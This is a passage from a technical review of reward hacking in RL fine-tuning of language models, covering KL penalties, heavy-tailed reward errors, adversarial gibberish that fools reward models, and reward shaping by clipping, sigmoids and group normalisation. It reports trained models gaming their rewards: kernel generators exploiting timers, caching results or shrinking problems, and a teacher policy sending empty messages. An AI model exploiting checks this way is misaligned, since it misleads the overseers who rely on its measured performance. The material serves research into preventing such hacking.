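The β in this bound can be any value for which Z is finite, not only the value used in training. If such a value exists, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average reward. As the divergence goes to zero, so does the gain in average reward. The same bound applies to the true reward, which is why catastrophic Goodhart leaves the average of a light-tailed true reward at its starting value.

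Kwa and colleagues also state a more optimistic theorem. The proxy is again U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, the average true reward of the optimal policy goes to infinity as β falls to zero.

This claim is too strong for the paper's definition of light tails, which includes the exponential distribution. Suppose V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and X is exponential with rate 1. The tilt again acts on each separately, moving the mean of V from 0 to 1/β and the rate of X from 1 to 1 − 1/β.

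| β | Gain in true reward | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 101 | 96 |

As β falls towards 1, the proxy reward goes to infinity while the true reward gains less than 1 point. No optimal policy exists when β ≤ 1, so the limit in the theorem doesn't exist. The theorem does hold if both tails are lighter than every exponential, as normal tails are. Light tails alone therefore don't guarantee the theorem's result, and a reward with an exponential tail needs a β safely above the value at which an optimal policy stops existing.

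El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same plateau with a different model of optimisation that keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. When the true reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the proxy's error is exponentially distributed, the average true reward rises with the threshold at first and then stays flat. If the error instead follows a power law with a heavier tail than the true reward, the proxy and the true reward can become negatively correlated among the top-scoring outputs.

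Their rough rule for such errors is that if the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.99 over ordinary outputs, keeping less than the top 14% may already be counter-productive. That is about as selective as taking the best of seven. A proxy can therefore correlate very well with the true reward on average and still have dangerous errors in the tail.

### Errors that depend on quality

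Independence is the less plausible of the two assumptions, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. They give a small example of what can go wrong. The true reward is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero for all other outputs. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of the true reward.

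Stronger selection on the proxy nevertheless stops helping. Nearly all the highest scores come from mediocre outputs with lucky errors, so the average true reward can't pass 1 in the limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but its assumptions imply 1, because the best of the mediocre outputs need the least luck.)

When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and depend on the true reward, selecting for high proxy scores can greatly reduce the true reward. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers a case where the true reward has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and errors tend to be larger where the true reward is lower. If the chance of an error above x is x^−3, the paper's formula implies that keeping only outputs with proxy scores above 100 lowers the average true reward to about one millionth. With the heavier tail x^−2, it falls only to about one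 ten-thousandth. The lighter tail reduces the true reward more in this case because an extreme error then requires an even lower true reward.

Dependence may also explain the fall in the gold score that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that outputs with large errors have features that people dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in open models. We can therefore use the tail of a reward to judge whether a KL budget limits the proxy, but not whether the true reward will rise within that budget.

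### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem shows that policies with enormous rewards and tiny divergences exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. In the power-law example, the reference model produces a score above 10,000 once in 10^12 outputs. The best score among ten million samples would be around 200, so reinforcement learning would at first have nothing higher to reinforce. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might grow as well.

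Training can still reach extreme scores if a path of small improvements leads to them. To test this, Kwa and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO. The reward was an ordinary reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted β automatically to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the model filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

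That run looks more like a case of the penalty growing too slowly than like the policy in the proof, which behaves normally 999 times in 1,000. A controller such as the one Ziegler and colleagues used raises β by at most 2% per batch, so it would need more than 1,000 batches to raise β a billionfold.

Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a less extreme test with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses group-normalised advantages. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a small reward model, the proxy, and raised the size of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign. This makes the tail heavy without changing which of two answers scores higher. With the original scores, the proxy reward stayed fairly close to the score from a stronger reward model. With the transformed scores and a KL penalty at β = 1, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed while the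 proxy reward kept rising.

A reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs, the usual measure of its quality, would be identical in all these runs, so it is a poor guide to how safely the scores can serve as a reward. The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the tail, because the transformation also changes the reward's scale (a score of 3 raised to the eighth power becomes 6,561) and therefore the effective strength of the penalty.

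Best-of-n selection involves no training, which removes one source of doubt about the results. Kwa and colleagues drew the true reward V and the error X independently from various distributions, picked the sample with the highest sum out of up to 65,536, and repeated this 100 times. In most cases the error had half the standard deviation of the true reward, so it caused only a fifth of the variance in scores before selection. With normal errors, the true reward rose steadily with n. With heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked at around 100 or 1,000 samples and then declined. With the heaviest-tailed error, which has infinite variance, selection never clearly improved the true reward.

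Teams use best-of-n with hundreds of samples, so a heavy tail can matter at realistic levels of optimisation. But a decline back towards the starting point is milder than a drop below it, which dependent errors can cause.

A KL target may create a further problem. Kwa and colleagues imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks the reward, and how extreme each hack is. Once the divergence reaches its limit, the policy can make its hacks more extreme only by hacking less often or giving up some quality. If hacks already supply most of the reward, hacking less often would reduce it far more than giving up some quality would. They therefore think the true reward would end up near its starting value, though their argument about incentives is plausible rather than proven.

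A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the team's blog post on the theorems, objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme outputs to learn such a policy, and that rewards that rare but large enough to matter would be obvious outliers in the logs. The team agreed and changed a claim that detection could be "impossible" to "difficult", but remains worried that future training methods might optimise without producing visible outliers. The objection seems right for present methods, and logging the highest reward in each batch, along with the output that received it, is an easy precaution.

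According to the same discussion, if the true reward V is also heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence limits neither V nor the error X, and almost any combination of the two is possible. If V and X are independent and one selects for high proxy scores, only the component with the heavier tail grows without limit, unless the tails are very similar. Profit may be an example. An unusually high profit could come from a great strategy or an accounting error, and the result of selecting for profit depends on which of the two produces extreme values more often.

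### When the reference model is a poor guide

A heavy-tailed reward makes the KL penalty fail. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that the penalty can also fail because of the reference model, even when the reward lies between 0 and 1.

The reference model usually began as an imitator of human text. A policy with a small KL divergence from such a model can still do things humans wouldn't do, even if the model itself is close to humans. This undermines one reason people trust the penalty, which is that staying close to an imitator of humans should rule those things out. Suppose a careful person never takes a certain action, while the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The divergence from the person to the imitator is only about 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence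 from the person.

Such errors matter most in situations unlike anything in the training data, where a good imitator has to spread its probability over many behaviours because the data don't rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then select whichever behaviour earns the most reward. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised imitator, a weighted mixture of all computable predictors in which each extra bit of program length halves a predictor's weight.

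Any program that predicts the human data well can be given an extra clause that makes it switch to maximising reward after some event E. If E has never happened, the longer program fits the past data exactly as well as the original. If the clause takes Δ extra bits, the imitator must give the switch a probability of at least about 2^−Δ when E occurs. A policy that makes the switch with certainty therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, however long it goes on maximising reward.

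The size of Δ depends mainly on how simple the reward and the event are to describe. With more training data, the simplest event that remains unprecedented becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. So the safe KL budget barely increases with more data.

No real model is such an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and a policy trained from Mixtral's internal activations played the teacher. The reward measured how positive the student's replies were. They first tried a fixed KL penalty but couldn't find a β that worked. At some values the penalty became negligible once the policy discovered a good strategy, and at higher values the policy never learned anything. They then built policies whose total KL divergence could not exceed 10 or 20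 nats per conversation.

With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to send empty messages. These tend to produce empty replies, which count as neutral and receive a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, because once both sides were sending empty messages, Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat policies and 89% with the 20-nat policies.

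With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy could always do something that the reference model does in only one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one of every 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the policy was much closer to Mixtral than to the human writing Mixtral was trained on.

The experiment supports the part of the argument about simple behaviours. It gives weaker support to the claim that the highest-reward behaviours are simple in general, which Cohen and colleagues say they haven't tested. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, empty messages were at least as frequent, although the KL divergence per token was lower. A low KL per token can therefore be misleading when outputs are long, and the total KL is better to monitor.

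One proposed remedy is a more pessimistic reference model. It assigns each action the lowest probability given by any sufficiently plausible model of the human, and assigns the remaining probability to asking for help. With high probability, a policy within a given KL divergence of this reference is also within that divergence of the real human. Nobody knows how to compute this reference efficiently, and it would ask for help often if the plausible models disagreed widely.

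Readers on the LessWrong page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* mostly questioned how much imitation can achieve. One pointed out that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another, replying to a defence of imitation, argued that rewards may extend to new situations better than behaviour does. For example, we can recognise a cure for malaria without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. Cohen and colleagues concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit superhuman performance. These objections concern the paper's proposed remedy and don't affect its criticism of the ordinary KL penalty.

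A third reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples in image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture fool a classifier. The reader suggested penalising outputs that look strange in summary as well as token by token. This might help, because a silent lesson would look very odd in a summary, but nobody in the discussion tested it.

### Testing a reward before training

The simplest test for heavy-tailed rewards is to generate many outputs from the reference model, score them and look at the highest scores. It is best to do this separately for each prompt, or at least to subtract each prompt's average, because the penalised objective applies to each prompt. Pooled scores can look heavy-tailed just because some prompts get higher scores than others, and they can hide a heavy tail that affects only one kind of prompt.

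A *Q-Q plot* compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a reference distribution, and gives a straight line if the two have the same shape. For the upper half of the scores, an exponential distribution is a more useful reference than a normal one, because an exponential tail is light but still bends upwards when compared with a normal distribution. On the exponential plot, a curve that bends downwards suggests a tail lighter than exponential, and one that keeps getting steeper suggests a heavy tail. This judgement depends on the few highest points, which are also the noisiest.

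The *Hill estimator* divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power law t^−a, the estimate should settle near 1/a over a range of k, so the earlier example would give about 0.33. If the estimate never settles, there is no evidence of a power law, but the tail could still be heavy in another way, such as e^(−√t).

The Hill estimator depends on where zero lies, which is a problem for Bradley-Terry reward models because their zero is arbitrary. A score of 4 above a cut-off of 2 contributes log(4/2), or 0.69. If we add 10 to every score, the same output contributes log(14/12), or 0.15. Anyone using the estimator should check that the conclusion holds under a few different shifts.

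Zhang, Li and colleagues instead plot the average of exp(s × reward) for increasing values of s and compare the curve with that of a normal distribution. At s = 1/β, this average estimates Z. The estimate from a sample is always finite, even if Z is infinite, so a useful check is how much of the total comes from the single highest score. If one output supplies most of it, the sample gives very little information about what the optimal policy at that β would do.

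Kwa and colleagues applied the first two plots to scores from two open reward models, Starling 7B and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The exponential plot showed one outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of the range, which would fit a power law of t^−5, but fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on Llama's text because nobody would use random tokens as a reference model.

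Sampling misses outputs rarer than about one in n, where n is the number of samples. A policy that always produces outputs from the top 1/n of the reference distribution has a KL divergence of log n nats from it. For 30,000 samples this is 10.3 nats, and PPO runs often go much further. Seeing the scores that a policy could reach at 50 nats might take about e^50 samples.

**Adversarial search.** To look further into the tail, Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring strings with a method developed for breaking chatbots' safety training. It repeatedly swaps tokens in a string and keeps the changes that raise the score. After 1,000 rounds on 133-token strings, the best string scored 2.24 under Starling and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama.

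Suppose a policy behaves like Llama 99% of the time and produces this string 1% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.01 × (1,340 + log 0.01), which is 13.35 nats. The paper reports a gain in average reward of 0.0257, but the expression beside it, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), gives 0.019. The reported gain would be correct if Llama's average reward were −0.3329. Either gain is very small for this much divergence. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could instead produce only the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own answers.

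We can turn such a result into a *break-even β*, which is the amount by which the output's reward exceeds the reference average, divided by the output's negative log-probability. If training uses a smaller β, always producing that output beats leaving the policy unchanged. For the Starling string, the break-even β is between 0.0014 and 0.0019, well below the usual settings. But this range applies only to the best string the search found, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2,000 possible strings.

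**Search by reinforcement learning.** A stronger search can give very different results. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2. Their method, TOMPA, trains a language model with GRPO but uses a fixed table to replace each token it writes with another before the reward model scores the text. This turns fluent writing into nonsense, so the training searches among kinds of nonsense that a normal language model would hardly ever write.

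They tested the attack on 100 prompts with eight responses each, and compared every response with an answer from GPT-5 to the same prompt.

| Text | Average score | Share beating the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| TOMPA, tokens read with another model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| TOMPA, tokens shuffled at random | 43.78 | 100% |

With shuffled tokens, all 800 responses scored higher than the GPT-5 answers. One response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog consisted of repeated programming terms and scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. On a reward model based on Qwen, 93% to 98% of the responses scored higher than the reference answers.

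Sampling would not have revealed this, because random tokens scored far below real answers and the shuffled responses averaged −18.15 before training. Short tests would not have revealed it either. In the version that used another model's vocabulary, the first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored over 30. The 133-token strings in the Starling search were too short to reveal such an effect, although Starling may not have the same flaw.

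TOMPA does not show that the reward is heavy-tailed, because it used no KL penalty in its attack and did not measure how improbable the gibberish would be under a normal reference model. We can still roughly estimate the break-even β from the gibberish's score, which was 26.3 points above that of the GPT-5 answers. If the gibberish were as improbable per token under a reference model as the Starling string was under Llama, about 10 nats, its 2,048 tokens would total about 20,000 nats and the break-even β would be 0.0013. But repetitive text is easier to predict, and at 1 nat per token the break-even β would be 0.013, close to the 0.01 and 0.02 that worked best for InstructGPT.

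Zhang, Li and colleagues repeated the attack with a KL penalty at β = 1, using a smaller attacking model and responses of up to 512 tokens. The target's score rose with the divergence, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The penalty seems to have failed here, but it would have a better chance of preventing gibberish in an ordinary run, because this set-up makes the attack easier. The penalty compares the attacker with its own original version, in the attacker's vocabulary. Text that is normal in that vocabulary becomes gibberish only when the target decodes the token numbers with a different one, so the attacker can produce gibberish with much less divergence than if it had to write it directly.

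The most informative test before training would therefore combine the two kinds of search by attacking the actual reward model at the full length of the planned outputs, and then computing each successful string's log-probability under the actual reference model. A break-even β above the planned one is a clear warning, but a lower one is weaker evidence of safety, since a policy trained for weeks may find strings that the test missed.

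## Bounding the reward itself

A ceiling on the reward limits how far any output, even gibberish, can score above the average. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward function also rules out catastrophic Goodhart.

### What a ceiling guarantees

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R. Then exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(R/β), and so does its average Z, so the exponential tilt exists for every β. The density ratio of the tilt is exp(r/β)/Z, so the tilt makes no output more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000, so an output that the reference model produces once in a billion samples would appear at most about once in 45,000.

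The ceiling also lowers the break-even β. For TOMPA's gibberish, the earlier estimate was about 0.013 at 1 nat per token. If no reward can exceed the average by more than 1, the figure falls to 0.0005.

This protection weakens quickly as β shrinks. At β = 0.01 the limit on the density ratio is e^100, which is too large to matter in practice. A ceiling on the reward also does little about common errors. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' simplified model, the faulty judge's scores never exceed 1, yet the optimal policy at β = 0.1 still produces almost only bad outputs.

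### Clipping and thresholds

The simplest way to cap a reward r is to clip it, replacing it with min(r, c), so that all outputs scoring above c earn the same reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried several values of c while training Gemma2-2B with PPO. Lower caps reduced the proxy reward and improved the policy's win rate against its starting point, as judged by another language model. Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

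The ceiling on the reward has to be fixed. Fu and colleagues also tried clipping each reward to within one standard deviation of the running mean, and the resulting policy lost almost every comparison with the model it started from. A likely reason is that the running mean rises with the policy's scores, which raises the ceiling.

Choosing c is harder than applying it. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) describe a method from Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) that finds a threshold for each reward and treats training as a constrained decision problem. They point out that finding the threshold requires ground-truth queries, which check the quality the reward stands for. On curves like Gao's, the natural threshold would be the proxy score at which the gold score peaks, but we can't find that peak from the proxy alone.

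The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to each output or to the average reward. In the earlier power-law example, one policy raised the average reward by 15 points with only 0.0003 nats of divergence, by making scores above a million appear once in 100,000 outputs. This policy would meet a target for the average while leaving nearly all its outputs unchanged. Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion about objectives that apply a sigmoid to the average reward. Because the sigmoid caps the gain from reward, policies can score better by reducing the divergence, and all near-optimal policies have a true reward close to the starting value. If the sigmoid applies to each output instead, one output in 100,000 can add at most 0.00001 to the average.

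### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang and colleagues derive a smoother upper bound from the Bradley-Terry model. They call an answer with score r good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer with score r_ref. Under the model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref).

1. To sample only good answers, Bayes' rule says to multiply π_ref(y) by the probability that y is good and rescale.
2. Raising that probability to the power 1/β makes the strength adjustable.
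3. The exponential tilt for a reward u multiplies π_ref(y) by exp(u/β). The two expressions agree if u is the log of the probability that y is good.

The reward to train on is therefore u = log σ(r − r_ref), which cannot exceed zero. Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation requires the exponential of the reward to be a probability, a condition that u meets and unbounded rewards violate.

Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With the raw reward and β = 1, the tilt multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 11 billion with the raw reward and 1.1 with the transformed one. A person would hardly notice the difference between two such answers, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

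A plain sigmoid also has a ceiling, but it treats poor answers differently:

| r − r_ref | Clipped at 5 | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 | 0.007 | −5.007 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 |
| 50 | 5 | 1.000 | −0.000 |

Well below the reference, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line with slope 1, so raising a very bad answer's original reward by one point raises its transformed reward by almost as much. The sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so the same improvement barely changes its output.

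Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, they set r_ref to the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they based it on the scores of variations of "I can't answer that". They trained with many values of β to compare the raw and transformed rewards at equal KL divergence. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. Policies trained on it also relied less on two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

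The log-sigmoid and the subtraction of r_ref are both necessary. Subtracting r_ref alone made no difference, as the tilt formula predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid alone made the results worse. The zero of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary, so without the subtraction, the log-sigmoid flattens before the answers are good on some prompts and never flattens on others.

The transform also helps when a model has to satisfy several rewards at once. Suppose one answer beats the references 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats them 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw rewards have the same sum, because the second answer's extra harmlessness offsets its poor helpfulness. With the transformed rewards, the tilt at β = 1 favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

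### Preference as Reward

Preference as Reward (PAR), a method from Fu and colleagues, uses the plain sigmoid. It trains on σ(r − r_ref), the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer to one from the reference model. With several reference answers, PAR averages the probabilities, although one answer turned out to be enough. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where training starts, so the reward rises quickly at first and then levels off.

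Their main comparison used about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and a reward model that picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass at β = 0.005. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model and scores out of ten on a conversation benchmark. Here μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the reward, and the minimum and maximum are also running values.

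| Reward used in training | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 4.56 |
| Unshaped, r | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardised, (r − μ)/s | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to μ ± s | 0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled, (r − min)/(max − min) | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7%. In a second pass of training, the win rates of this method and of the rescaled reward fell, while PAR's stayed roughly the same.

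The comparison disadvantages the alternatives because every method used the same small β. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so PAR at β = 0.005 resembles training on the raw reward with a β of at least 0.02. Dividing the reward by a range of, say, 20 points would be equivalent to using β = 0.1, where Fu and colleagues found that even the unshaped reward did better. Some of PAR's lead may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty. Wang and colleagues needed a β two to four times smaller for the log-sigmoid than for the raw reward to cover similar divergences, but their smallest value for helpfulness was still about 0.02, so the log-sigmoid's poor result at 0.005 doesn't contradict theirs.

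At such a small β, PAR's sigmoid keeps hacked answers from dominating only if honest answers score high enough to reach its flat part. Suppose a hacked answer scores 50 points above the reference and the best honest answer scores 5 above it. At β = 0.005, the tilt raises the probability of the hacked answer relative to the honest one by a factor of only 3.8. If the best honest answer scores just 2 points above the reference, the factor is more than 20 billion.

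The second set of experiments compared PAR with the unshaped reward on HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpful dialogues, using four base models and several training algorithms. With PPO on Gemma2-9B, the unshaped run's win rate fell to zero, while PAR stayed stable. The proxy reward also collapsed in the unshaped run, so reward hacking can't be the whole explanation. PPO trains a *critic*, a second network that predicts future reward, and Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make its predictions unstable.

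PAR made less difference with GRPO, which fits this argument because GRPO has no critic. On Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate of the unshaped run fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while its proxy reward kept rising. The PAR run showed the same pattern, but its win rate ended near 0.62. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped run finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR hardly improves the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that training can be stopped over a longer period and still give a good model. They also found that the reward model's predicted preferences matched the judge's win rates only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to r − r_ref of about 1.4. PAR still rewards improvement beyond that point, so capping the reward there might work better.

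### The ceiling in group normalisation

Algorithms that normalise the advantage within a group already limit how large it can be, whatever the reward. For G samples from one prompt, let d be the amount by which one reward exceeds the group's average. The deviations sum to zero, so the other G − 1 sum to −d, and their squares sum to at least d²/(G − 1). Adding d² and dividing by G shows that the variance is also at least d²/(G − 1). The advantage is d divided by the standard deviation, so it is at most √(G − 1).

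With eight samples, the advantage can be at most 2.65. If seven rewards are 0, the eighth gets this advantage whether it is 1 or a million. Code that divides by G − 1 when it computes the variance has a slightly lower limit, which *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives as 2.47.

Normalising rewards within each group prevents one extreme score from causing a very large update, and it removes the benefit of making a rare hack more extreme. But the hacked output still gets the largest possible advantage, so training makes it more common. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the advantage of each success as √((G − k)/k) when k of the G samples succeed. The same formula applies to k equally successful hacks. In a group of eight, the advantage falls from 2.65 for a single hack to 1 when half the samples are hacks, and reaches zero only when all of them are.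 In Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiment with artificially heavy-tailed scores, true quality collapsed even though GRPO normalised the rewards.

An outlier also shrinks the differences between the other answers' advantages. If seven legitimate answers score from 1 to 7 and a hacked one scores a million, all seven get an advantage of about −0.38, and the best and worst of them differ by only 0.00002. *GOPO* (2026) avoids this by replacing rewards with their ranks, which keeps every advantage between −2 and 2 and preserves the order of the legitimate answers, though the hacked answer still ranks first.

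At the other extreme, normalisation magnifies trivial differences. If seven answers score 0.5 and one scores 0.501, the last one gets a normalised score of 2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer of the eight. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* points out that when such differences are measurement noise, the noise determines which answers training reinforces.

Normalisation also changes the weight of the KL penalty relative to the raw reward. In the group with a score of a million, the standard deviation is about 330,000, so the penalty becomes about 330,000 times stronger. In the group with a score of 0.501, the penalty becomes about 3,000 times weaker. The penalty is meant to hold back small, unreliable gains, but normalisation makes it weakest in the groups where the gains are smallest.

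### Rewards for faster GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Developers want fast kernels, so speed-up is the obvious reward. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained the language model DeepSeek-V3 to write faster versions of the 250 reference programs in KernelBench, a standard benchmark.

In Li and colleagues' initial version, 82 of the 250 generated programs exploited the timer. The timer measured only the main queue of GPU work, so these programs moved work to other queues, and the overall speed-up appeared to be 18 times. Other programs reduced the size of the problem, reused cached results from earlier inputs, or returned an object that postponed the calculation until after the timing. After the team fixed the timing and added checks, the mean speed-up was 3.12 times and the median 1.42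 times.

They also clipped the normalised reward to between −1.5 and 1.5, so that no single high-scoring solution, legitimate or not, would dominate training. They justified the limit by arguing that a 1.5-fold speed-up is already significant, but this confuses two units, because the limit is in standard deviations from the mean, not speed-ups.

Later systems mostly limit how much the speed-up can add to the reward. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) caps the speed-up at 3, since larger ones are uncommon for current models and often come from timing errors. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) uses the squared logarithm of the speed-up with a cap at 4, and *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses the logarithm with a cap at 16. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of −1 for a wrong kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2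 if it is more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and 3 if it also beats PyTorch's compiler by that margin.

The table, in which s is the speed-up, compares an honest kernel that doubles the speed with a hacked one that passes the correctness tests and appears 100 times faster. The honest kernel beats both of Dai's baselines.

| Reward for a correct kernel | Honest, 2× | Hacked, "100×" |
|---|---|---|
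| s | 2 | 100 |
| 1 + min(s, 3) (Liu and colleagues) | 3 | 4 |
| 1.4 + min(0.375 (log₂ s)², 1.5) (*AMDKernelVault*) | 1.78 | 2.9 |
| log₂ s, clipped to between −0.5 and 4, times a constant (*Multi-turn RL*) | 1 | 4 |
| Milestones (Dai and colleagues) | 3 | 3 |

Every ceiling greatly reduces the advantage of hacking, but a hacked kernel still earns the maximum. *MusaCoder* (2026) instead treats anomalous speed-ups as failures. This removes the incentive to produce them but requires a rule for distinguishing hacks from exceptionally fast legitimate kernels. The largest speed-up in Li's corrected results was 120×. For speed-ups above 3×, Li and colleagues repeat the measurement on another GPU, which detects random timing errors but not a hack that works on both machines.

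Much of the protection against reward hacking therefore has to come from the checks. Liu and colleagues reject programs that never run the kernel they define, after finding that some skipped the real computation during timing. They also tested AutoTriton, a model that other researchers had trained on correctness alone, and found that about 10% of its kernels on the easiest KernelBench tasks were hacks. A cap on speed-up could not have prevented these, because AutoTriton's reward had no speed term. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) attributes such hacks to testing kernels in isolation, which can't fully capture how they behave in real software. It runs each kernel inside a complete framework and keeps the timer in a separate process that the kernel can't reach.

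Bounding the reward can also improve real performance. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, training on the raw speed-up produced kernels that were on average 1.25 times as fast as the compiler's, and faster on 60.4% of tasks. With the milestone reward, the figures were 2.11 times and 96.8%, even though this reward stops increasing after a 5% improvement. Dai and colleagues attribute the raw reward's weaker results to outliers and a bias towards easy kernels. Making one easy kernel ten times as fast adds 9 to the raw reward, as much as making 90 hard ones 1.1 times as fast, so training concentrates on the easy kernel.

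### What a ceiling costs

Kwa and colleagues warn that a bounded reward can create a new error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Their example is a stock-trading agent, which has no incentive to consider huge gains or losses if training clips its profits. Suppose a strategy earns 1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 200 on the other. Its average profit is −1.01 a day. If we clip each day's result to between −1 and 1, the average becomes +0.98, so training would favour a strategy that loses money. Clipping is safer when the size of the score matters little. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip score changes to the same range.

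Taking the logarithm is a compromise for rewards that are always positive, such as speed-up. If the chance of a speed-up above t is proportional to 1/t, the chance that its natural logarithm exceeds u is proportional to e^(−u). The heavy tail becomes exponential, and the tilt exists for β above 1. Each doubling of speed still adds the same amount to the reward, however fast the kernel already is. Capping the logarithm would also allow smaller values of β, and developers can set the cap well above any speed-up they consider plausible, so that it rarely affects legitimate kernels.

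## Divergences that limit how far any one output is favoured

Clipping a reward can hide the rare day when a trading strategy loses 200, so some rewards have to keep their full range. For these, developers can change the penalty so that training can't make any output vastly more likely than it was under the reference model.

### Why KL barely notices a huge ratio

An output's contribution to the KL divergence is its probability under the policy times the log of its density ratio. For a rare output, this can be small even when the ratio is enormous, because the probability is small and the logarithm grows slowly. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where the chance of a reward above t is t^−3, one policy made scores above 10,000 a billion times more likely. Only one output in a thousand then scored that high, so the KL divergence was about 0.02 nats.

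The *χ² (chi-squared) divergence* averages the ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1.

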